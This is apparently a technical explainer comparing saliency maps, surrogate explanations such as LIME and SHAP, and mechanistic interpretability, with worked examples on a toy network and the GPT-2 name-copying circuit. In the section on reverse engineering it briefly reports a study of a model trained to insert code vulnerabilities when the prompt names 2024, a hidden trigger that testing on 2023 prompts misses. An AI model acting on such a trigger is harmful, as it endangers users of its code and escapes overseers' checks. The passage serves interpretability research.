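# Mechanistic interpretability compared with saliency maps and post-hoc explainable AI

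## What are saliency maps, surrogate models and mechanistic interpretability?

Saliency maps, surrogate models and mechanistic interpretability are three ways to explain why a trained neural network produces a given output. A saliency map scores each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph, for its influence on the output, and displays the scores as a heat map. A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to the network's behaviour and interpreted in its place. Both are forms of post-hoc explainable AI, which explains networks that are already trained and weren't built to be interpretable. Mechanistic interpretability also starts from a trained network, but aims to reverse engineer the computation inside it, including what each internal part detects and how the parts combine. The name dates from a time when researchers were finding faults in saliency maps, and it marked a break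 with that approach.

People want explanations partly because a model can score well on a test by relying on patterns that don't hold elsewhere. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. Explanations of individual predictions showed that the output depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On web pages about the same two subjects, where such quirks of the newsgroup data didn't help, accuracy was 57.3%, not far above chance.

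### A trained network as a function

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into output numbers, such as a score for each class of object. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

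Some networks are small enough to write out in full. Take f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2), whose output rises with the sum of its two inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. One hidden neuron is enough to compute it:

h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and f = 1 − h.

If both inputs are 0, then h is 1 and the output is 0. If both inputs are 1, the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so h is 0 and the output is 1. The hidden neuron is easy to interpret because it measures how far the inputs together fall short of 1, and the output layer subtracts that shortfall from 1. It is harder to decide how much of the output to attribute to each input when both are 1, since either alone would have been enough.

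Networks in use are far too large to read this way. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) visualises an image classifier with five convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, followed by fully connected layers ending in 1,000 class scores. This classifier, tiny by later standards, learned its weights from 1.2 million labelled photographs.

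### One photograph, three explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a classifier that mislabels some huskies as wolves. They picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

A gradient saliency map, the kind that Simonyan and colleagues introduced, scores each pixel by how much a very small change in it would affect the "wolf" score. One backward pass through the network, the same sort of calculation used in training, produces the scores for the whole image. Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and they used their maps to locate objects in a 2013 image-recognition contest. Their error rate was 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%, a respectable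 result for a network trained without object outlines or bounding boxes. But locating the object is different from explaining the output. On the husky photograph, an accurate map should highlight the snow and so fail to locate the animal. A map that does trace the animal is only weak evidence that the network used the animal to produce its output.

A surrogate model is built from the network's inputs and outputs alone. LIME, proposed by Ribeiro and colleagues, cuts the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the network's "wolf" score for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model to those scores, counting copies close to the original more heavily and keeping only a handful of patches. The patches with the largest positive weights are the explanation. The procedure does not depend on the type of model, so it works equally well on a neural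 network and on a forest of decision trees.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier and its explanations on 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but a husky on snow was labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow was labelled "husky". At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After they saw the same images with LIME's patches, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study was small, and no comparison group looked at the images twice without explanations, so some of the change may come from the second look. Still, the explanations led nearly all the students to a fault that the experimenters had planted.

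A mechanistic account would explain the network's output in terms of its parts. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best example to follow, a circuit in Google's image classifier InceptionV1. The network's early layers contain detectors for edges and curves, and later neurons respond to fur, eyes and snouts. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and their outputs then meet in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. An account of "wolf" in a well-trained network would presumably take this form, tracing the weights that lead from heads, fur and perhaps background to the final score.

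A mechanistic account of the snow classifier would look different. Ribeiro and colleagues made the classifier by fitting a linear model to activations from an early layer of an Inception network, before anything like a snout detector. The account would probably show large positive weights on a few simple features, such as pale, even areas low in the frame, and perhaps no feature specific to snow. If it were right, setting those weights to zero should stop snow from producing the label "wolf". The patches are enough for deciding whether to deploy the classifier, but a mechanistic account would be useful to someone who wanted to repair it without retraining or find out what besides snow triggers the same label.

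### From saliency to circuits

The two approaches began close together. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) showed which patterns excite the internal feature maps in each layer of an image classifier. They also covered parts of the input image to see which ones mattered for the classification. Simonyan and colleagues published their gradient maps a month later, and LIME followed in 2016. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented SHAP, which gives each input feature an importance value for a particular prediction. They proved that within a certain class of such scores, only one solution has a set of properties they considered desirable.

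By 2020, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps. In March of that year, Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published *Zoom In*, the first article in the Circuits thread, a series of studies of the neurons and weights of vision models. They compared their programme to cell biology after the microscope, and asked what would happen if people were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing single neurons and their connections. They acknowledged that their main claims were speculative: that networks consist of understandable internal features, that weights connect these features into meaningful circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the last claim.

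Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which was first used publicly in the Circuits thread. Saphra and Wiegreffe report in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that he has repeatedly confirmed he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency methods, which were meeting growing scepticism. They credit a 2021 Anthropic report by Elhage and colleagues with the first explicit definition, which likens the work to a programmer reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. The term has since spread to a good deal of research that fits neither the contrast with saliency methods nor the comparison with reconstructing source code.

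### A definition in two parts, and four terms

A stricter definition is more useful for comparing methods. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require a mechanistic analysis to examine the model's intermediate activations, components or learned weights. The analysis must also support causal claims by changing something inside the model and observing the effect. By this definition, mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts compute its outputs, using causal tests to check the explanations.

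A method can meet either requirement without the other. Covering part of a photograph is an intervention, but the result is about the input, not the network's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as "contains a verb", from a network's activations. It does concern the internals, but it shows only that the information is present, not whether the network uses it. Barez and colleagues count a probe as mechanistic once researchers intervene on the direction it has found. Gradient saliency is harder to classify because computing the gradient requires the weights, but the finished map describes pixels, so it does not count as mechanistic. By the same standard, the work on the dog-head circuit was unfinished in 2020, because Olah and colleagues had read the circuit off the weights but left the test, which was to edit those weights, for a later article.

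An *internal feature* is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as a curve at a certain angle. Sometimes a single neuron represents it, but more generally it corresponds to a direction, which is a particular mixture of the neurons in a layer. Barez and colleagues add that a feature's activation should both predict the property and causally affect behaviour that involves it. An *input feature* is part of the input itself, such as a pixel or a word.

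A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of its receptive field with windows at the top. The weights from the wheel and window features to that neuron form a small circuit. In the network for min(1, x1 + x2), the hidden neuron and its connections are the whole circuit.

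*Superposition* is the storage of more internal features than a layer has neurons. InceptionV1 has a car detector in one layer, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. In a toy case, a layer has two neurons, so its activations are points on a plane, and three features point in directions 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, measuring along its own direction gives 1, and measuring along the other two gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0. When two are active together, each measures only 0.5. Superposition therefore causes little error as long as the features seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs. But it makes the network harder to interpret, because single neurons then respond to unrelated things; one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It remains a hypothesis that large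 language models work this way, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which such mixed neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder D rebuilds h by adding up a few entries from a learned dictionary of directions. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

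‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the squared term penalises poor reconstruction, the other term pushes most of z towards zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Each dictionary entry is a *latent*. To find out what a latent stands for, researchers or automated pipelines look at the inputs that activate it most. Barez and colleagues warn that many latents may have no causal role in the network at all, so a latent is only a candidate for an internal feature until someone intervenes on it.

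Saliency maps, surrogate models and mechanistic accounts also grew up with different tests and different audiences:

| | Question | Object explained | Usual test | Usual user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Saliency map** | Which input features influenced this output most? | One output, in terms of its input | Whether the highlighted pixels fall where people expect, or whether covering them changes the output | Developers who debug or audit a model |
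| **Surrogate model** | What simple model behaves like the network, near this input or overall? | The network's behaviour as a sealed box | How closely the surrogate matches the network's outputs, and whether people judge the network better with its help | People deciding whether to trust a prediction or deploy a model, including non-experts |
| **Mechanistic interpretability** | Which internal parts compute this behaviour, and how? | Internal features, weights and circuits | Whether changing those parts changes the behaviour as the account predicts | Researchers, many of them working on AI safety |

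## How is an input attribution or a surrogate explanation computed?

Methods that score input features measure either a sensitivity or an attribution. A sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when an input feature changes by a tiny amount. An attribution, in the strict sense, is a feature's share of the difference between the network's output for the given input and its output for an uninformative reference input.

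In the small network from the previous section, f(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2), both slopes are 0 at (1, 1) because a small change to either input doesn't affect the output. Yet the output is 1 higher than at (0, 0), which leaves a difference of 1 to divide between the inputs. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use this network to illustrate the problem, which they call saturation.

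### Plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a particular image x it behaves almost as if it were:

f(z) ≈ f(x) + Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − xᵢ), with wᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ measured at x.

Their saliency map shows |wᵢ| for each pixel, or the largest of the three values if the pixel has red, green and blue channels. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so a bright spot on the map may mark a pixel that would lower the score if it were made brighter. Each value measures how sensitive the score is to a change in that pixel, not how much of the current score the pixel accounts for.

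Guided backpropagation alters the backward pass that computes the gradient. Ordinarily a ReLU neuron passes the signal back if it was active on this input and blocks it otherwise. The guided version also blocks every negative signal:

signal out = signal in × [neuron active] × [signal in > 0],

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced the method to visualise what the higher layers of an image network had learned, and its pictures are cleaner than those of its predecessor. But the score is no longer a slope of the network's function. In the network f = 1 − h, the signal that arrives at the hidden neuron is always −1, so guided backpropagation scores both inputs 0 even at (0.2, 0.3), where the true slopes are 1. Its maps also did badly in later randomization tests.

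Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer instead of on pixels. This layer holds a set of feature maps, each a coarse grid of activations that records where in the image some pattern occurs. Write Aₖ(p) for the activation of map k at position p, y for the class score, and Z for the number of positions. Then

αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂y/∂Aₖ(p), and L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p)).

The weight αₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to map k, and L(p) is the sum of the weighted activations at position p. The ReLU sets L(p) to zero at positions that count against the class. In the VGG networks, the grid has only 14 by 14 cells. When it is enlarged to cover the photograph, it can show where a cat is but not the stripes that identify it as a tiger cat.

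Grad-CAM's advantage is that its map depends strongly on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), the "cat" map covers only the cat, while guided backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for both animals. Boxes drawn around objects using Grad-CAM maps had an error rate of 56.5% on one VGG network, against 61.1% for plain gradient maps. The score is an average slope multiplied by an activation. If the network averages each feature map and feeds the averages to a linear output layer, the values of L before the ReLU add up to the class score, apart from a constant factor and the output layer's constant term. In other architectures, they need not add up to any particular quantity.

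### Multiplying the slope by the input

The simplest way to turn a slope into something like feature i's share of the output is to multiply it by the input, which gives xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a linear model, this is exactly the amount that feature i adds to the output. For a network, it estimates how much the output would fall if xᵢ went to 0, assuming the slope stayed constant. The method therefore uses an all-zero reference input, even if the user didn't choose one.

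Multiplying the gradient by the input may sharpen the picture, but at (1, 1) it still gives 1 × 0 = 0, although Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that it mitigates saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out another oddity with a single neuron, ReLU(x − 10). As x passes 10, the output rises gradually from 0, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10, and the constant contributes −10 to balance it.

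Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, looks quite different. It starts with the output and passes it backwards one layer at a time, and each neuron divides what it receives among its own inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ) Rₖ.

Here Rₖ is the relevance that neuron k has received, aⱼ is the activation of neuron j in the layer below, wⱼₖ is the weight between them, and zₖ is the total input to k, including its constant term. Practical versions add a small number to zₖ to avoid dividing by a value close to zero, and some treat positive and negative contributions differently.

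In a ReLU network, the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input. An active neuron's activation equals its total input, so zₖ cancels between one layer and the next, leaving the input multiplied by the weights along the active paths. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) reports the equivalence for all networks with piecewise linear activations. At (1, 1), the hidden neuron of the small network is inactive, so the rule attributes the whole output to the constant 1 in the formula 1 − h and nothing to the inputs.

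### Taking an input away

Occlusion dispenses with slopes and makes a real change to the input. The score is

f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced by a reference value).

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map responded to the lettering, but the classification depended most on the wheels.

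The method has to run the network once for every position of the square, and it can miss features when either one alone is enough to produce the output. In the small network, removing the first input leaves the output unchanged, since f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0, and the same holds for the second. The method would have to remove both inputs together to show that either matters.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

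Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, get around the flat region by adding up slopes along the whole way from the reference input r to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (r + α(x − r)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point r + α(x − r) moves in a straight line from r to x. In the example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both inputs equal α and their sum is 2α. The slope for each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The integral is therefore 0.5, and each input receives 0.5. For a real network, software averages the gradients at evenly spaced points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact integral, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

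The two scores add up to 1, the full difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0). This property is *completeness*:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(r).

Completeness follows from calculus, since the slopes along a path must add up to the total change. It lets a reader treat the scores as shares of the prediction, which a plain gradient map does not allow. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs for −3%.

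Completeness fixes the total but not how to divide it among the inputs. If the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), all of the rise happens while x1 is growing, so x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0, and the scores are still complete. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it gives equal scores to inputs that play interchangeable roles. They also claimed that their method is the only one of its kind with a certain set of desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that others have since found counterexamples to the original claims. It provides four new sets of axioms that do single out the method within a defined class, though these results only support choosing the method if one accepts the axioms.

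The axiom of *implementation invariance* is especially relevant to a comparison with mechanistic work. It requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. Integrated gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function the network computes. Shrikumar and colleagues' own method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference input. It also gives 0.5 and 0.5 in the example, but it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. That is a defect in a method meant to explain how the output depends on the input. However, a method that satisfies the axiom can reveal only what a network computes, not how it does so.

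The scores also depend on the reference input. In the small network, moving the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes both scores from 0.5 to 0, because the output is 1 at both the reference and the input, which leaves no difference to divide between the scores. With a black image as reference, a black pixel always scores 0, because xᵢ − rᵢ is 0. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, observe that integrated gradients then fail to highlight the body of a black object. One remedy is to average the scores over many reference inputs.

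### Shapley values

SHAP takes its formula from cooperative game theory, where the problem is how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Let v(S) be the network's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The factor in front has a simple meaning. Imagine that the features arrive one at a time in random order, and record how much the expected output changes when feature i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders. In the example, with absent inputs set to 0, x1 adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is 0.5, and so is that of x2.

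The Shapley values match the integrated gradients because the example is symmetric. At (1, 3), the straight path from (0, 0) reaches the flat region a quarter of the way along, when x1 has grown by 0.25 and x2 by 0.75. These increases are their integrated gradients. The Shapley values are still 0.5 each, because either input alone is still enough. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar disagreement for min(x1, x2) and called preferring one answer "somewhat subjective".

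An exact calculation needs v for every set of features, and with n features there are 2ⁿ sets, far too many for a photograph in which each pixel gets a score. Most models also can't accept an input with parts missing. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate v by filling the gaps with values from other data, usually assuming that the features are independent. These background data serve as the reference input. If they consist of the four corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), all equally likely, the average output is 0.75 and each input at (1, 1) gets a score of only 0.125, because the scores now explain why the output is above that average rather than above 0.

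### LIME's weighted local fit

LIME describes each altered copy of the input by a list z′ of ones and zeros, which record whether each word or image patch is present. It then looks for the linear model g(z′) = b + Σ wᵢz′ᵢ that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

and has no more than K nonzero weights. D measures the distance between the copy z and the original x, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence fades with distance. Each weight wᵢ estimates what the presence of feature i adds to the output among inputs close to this one.

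For the small network there are only four copies, the corners of a square, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, the best fit is

g = 0.25 + 0.5x1 + 0.5x2.

The slopes match the integrated gradients and Shapley values, but a different weighting can change the slopes. If each removed input divides a copy's weight by ten, they shrink to about 0.09, because the fit depends mostly on (1, 1) and its two neighbours, where the output is always 1. The meaning of "local" in LIME therefore depends on the choice of σ.

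Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights makes this regression return Shapley values. For a copy with s of its n features present, the weight is

(n − 1) / [C(n, s) × s × (n − s)],

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s features from n. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all absent, so the fit must match the network exactly at both ends. In the example this forces the intercept to 0 and makes the slopes sum to 1, and the best remaining choice is 0.5 for each. This method, Kernel SHAP, needs fewer runs of the network than direct sampling of Shapley values for similar accuracy. LIME's own weights don't generally produce Shapley values. The slopes of the unweighted fit do so here only because there are just two inputs.

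### Why 0 and 0.5 are both right

| Method | Scores at (1, 1) for x1 and x2 | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | How fast does the output change if this input changes slightly? |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | 0 and 0 | How much would this input supply if its present slope held all the way from 0? |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | How far does the output fall if this input alone goes to 0? |
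| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | How much of the rise comes through this input if both grow together from 0? |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | How much does this input add, on average over the orders of arrival? |
| Unweighted linear surrogate | slopes 0.5 and 0.5, intercept 0.25 | How much does this input add in the linear model closest to f on the four corners? |

Every row is correct for the same function, but each method answers a different question. An engineer who wants to know whether a small measurement error in x1 could affect the output needs the gradient, and a gradient of 0 means that a small enough error would have almost no effect. Someone who can switch off only one input needs occlusion. Someone dividing credit for the output among the inputs needs a complete method, and 0.5 is the fair share for x1 by symmetry. Readers make mistakes when they use a score to answer the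 wrong question, such as taking the gradient of 0 as proof that x1 played no part, or the share of 0.5 as a prediction that the output would halve without x1.

The methods are also more alike than their formulas look. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework in which eight of them, including occlusion, plain gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP, fit a simple model to the network in some neighbourhood of the input. They differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the error. In this framework, a plain gradient describes the plane tangent to f at the input. At (1, 1) this plane is flat at height 1, so it matches f exactly near the input but is off by 1 at (0, 0).

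### A surrogate is a second model

Besides a list of scores, LIME produces a surrogate model whose predictions can be wrong. The unweighted surrogate predicts 1.25 at (1, 1), a value that f never reaches, and 0.25 at (0, 0), where f is 0. It accounts for two thirds of the variation in f over the four corners. Without a measure of fit like this, a reader can't tell whether the slopes describe the network or only the surrogate.

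Ribeiro and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user. They also tested LIME on sparse logistic regression and small decision tree classifiers of book and DVD reviews. These classifiers used at most ten words for any one review, and the researchers knew which ones. LIME's explanations recovered over 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME finds the features such models use, but weaker evidence for deep networks, where nobody has a list of the correct features to check against. The test also didn't measure whether the explanations gave those words accurate weights.

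The choice of surrogate can itself cause failures. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of present or absent patches can express that rule, because the tone belongs to the whole image. No linear model will fit well if the network's output is highly nonlinear even among close copies of the input. A good fit means only that the surrogate matches the network's outputs on the kind of copies used to test it, and the surrogate could compute those outputs in an entirely different way.

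### Which methods are still in use

In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues describe SHAP as widely adopted, which they attribute to its efficient kernel approximation. They describe Grad-CAM as widely used to show which regions of an image matter to a convolutional network. These are researchers' judgements, not counts of users, and they don't extend into 2026. SHAP and LIME also work on models that have no gradients, but they can be slow. In Ribeiro and colleagues' original tests, LIME took under 3 seconds to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about 10 minutes to explain one from an Inception image network.

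Gradient methods are faster, so they suit large datasets and applications that need immediate answers. Integrated gradients are also useful for debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues used them to find that a question-classification network treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. By 2024 the method had a family of variants, most of which aim to remove visual noise from its maps, but Wang and colleagues judged that the noise persisted. Guided backpropagation and LRP still appear in the reviews of 2024 and 2025, though this doesn't show how widely they are used. Gradient methods are now also applied to a network's internal components. Zhang and colleagues class attribution patching, a mechanistic interpretability tool, as a gradient method that scores these components instead of pixels or words.

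## What does reverse engineering explain that an input attribution cannot?

Two networks can agree on every input that anyone has tried and still compute their outputs in different ways. The function min(1, x1 + x2) is simple enough to build twice. Network A is the one from the earlier examples, with a single hidden neuron:

A(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2).

Network B has two hidden neurons, and its output is the difference between them:

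B(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

When x1 + x2 is at least 0, both networks return min(1, x1 + x2). At (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input, both therefore get a slope of 0 and an integrated gradient of 0.5 for each input, and the same scores from occlusion, Shapley values and LIME. Guided backpropagation scores both inputs 0 in A and 1 in B, because its rule for blocking negative signals depends on how the network is wired, but those scores don't help anyone work out what either network does.

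The activations are more informative. At (1, 1), A's hidden neuron is at 0, so its output is the constant 1. B's neurons are at 2 and 1, so its output is 2 − 1. Network A subtracts from 1 any amount by which the sum of the inputs falls short of 1, while B takes the sum and subtracts any excess over 1. B's first neuron can't go below 0, so someone who knows the formula can predict that as the sum decreases, B's output stops falling once the sum reaches 0, while A's keeps falling. At (−1, 0), A returns −1 and B returns 0.

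Running both networks at (−1, 0), or computing attributions there, would also show the difference. That is easy for networks with two inputs, but nobody can run a language model on every possible text, and knowing the mechanism helps in choosing which untested inputs to try. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that use only 2023 prompts can't distinguish that model from a harmless one.

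Sometimes no amount of testing on inputs can show how a network will respond to a repair. Subtracting a third neuron, ReLU(−x1 − x2), from B's output makes B equal to A everywhere, yet the two would still respond differently. At (1, 1), setting A's hidden neuron to 0 leaves the output at 1, while setting B's second neuron to 0 raises it to 2.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

The same kind of analysis is much harder for a real language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted it for GPT-2 small. They tested the model on a task they called indirect object identification, which involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary". A person could do this by listing the names so far, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the other.

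GPT-2 small processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and each of the model's 12 layers adds to it. A layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each position separately. An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at every position up to and including the current one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more attention that position gets, and the more its value contributes to what the head adds at the current position. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

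Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the two names in either order. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports only 79.7% accuracy for the same model, so the success rate depends on the choice of prompts and scoring.

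To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the output using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's activation with its value from a matching sentence that had three unrelated names. They let the change travel only along a chosen path, such as straight to the output, and held the other heads fixed. If the logit difference dropped, the path carried information the task needs. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 had a large positive effect on the output through the direct path, and two later heads had a negative effect. The researchers then looked for earlier heads that influenced those three, and repeated this until they reached the first layers.

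The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. In the order in which the model runs, its main steps are:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend back to the first. *Induction heads* detect the repetition by another route. *Previous token heads* have already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the word after the first "John" carries a trace of that name, which the induction heads match.
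2. At the final word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and collect the information that this name is a repeat. They add it to the queries of the next group of heads.
3. *Name mover heads*, also at "to", attend to names earlier in the sentence and copy what they attend to into the output. The S-inhibition heads steer them away from "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

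Two further groups complete the circuit. *Negative name mover heads* lower the logit of the name they attend to, possibly to limit the model's loss when it is wrong. *Backup name mover heads* take over the copying if someone disables the regular name movers.

The researchers checked several of these roles separately. They calculated what each name mover would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the four S-inhibition heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John", as the account predicts.

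The most informative experiment concerned what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the repeated name ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the fourth word"). Wang and colleagues built sentences that altered one signal or the other, and inserted the S-inhibition heads' activations from those sentences into the original run. Inverting the position signal alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Inverting the name signal alone only reduced it to 1.77. The results roughly fit

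logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t.

Here p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for an inverted one, and t works the same way for the name signal, with 0 for an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference. So the heads pass information mostly through a pointer to the repeated name. The pointer probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences, because taking the activations from sentences with longer openings made no difference. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, uses the same two signals as variables in its causal model of the task.

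### How well the account held up

To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced each head activation outside it with that activation's average over the sentences that had three unrelated names. Replacing an activation with an uninformative value like this is called ablation. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference.

That test was weaker than it sounds, because a simpler circuit with half as many heads came even closer to the full model (a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46), although it left out the backup heads. Those heads matter, because when the researchers disabled all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Kadem and Zheng (2026) make the general point in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that removing one of two redundant parts has little effect. Occlusion has the same weakness at (1, 1).

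Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. The 26-head circuit matched the model when they removed heads at random or one class at a time, while the simpler circuit did not. But when they deliberately searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the effect they were trying to explain, so their account is still missing something important.

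Knowing the circuit did lead to a successful prediction, though. If the model identifies the wrong answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the right answer should cause errors. The researchers inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the model preferred the wrong answer, "John", 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they mentioned John a third time instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

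"Interpretability in the Wild" could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how induction heads come to supply a position signal. It also left the role of the MLPs largely unexplained. Knocking out any one of them except the first did little harm, but knocking out all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) re-examined the task using sparse autoencoder latents instead of whole heads. Its circuits closely agree with the head-level circuit, but they vary depending on which name comes first. In "When John and Mary went to the store", one latent marks a name that follows "and", and the name movers use it to find "Mary". This mechanism can't work when "Mary" comes first, because it no longer follows "and". Wang and colleagues had mixed the two orders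 together and guessed that the keys at the correct name carried little task-specific information.

### A saliency map of the same sentence

Input attribution methods can score the words of this sentence too. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) applies occlusion and integrated gradients to text, using a mask token as the reference input. GPT-2 has no mask token, but a neutral word could serve instead. With the logit difference as the output, the map would probably highlight "Mary", because without it the model would have little basis for favoring that name, and the second "John", which marks John as the wrong answer. A reader could correctly conclude that the model's choice depends on both names.

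But the map would look much the same whether the model passed forward the name "John" or a pointer to its position, because both signals come from the same words. Because it gives only one score per word, the map also can't show the backup heads, which matter only after someone interferes with the model.

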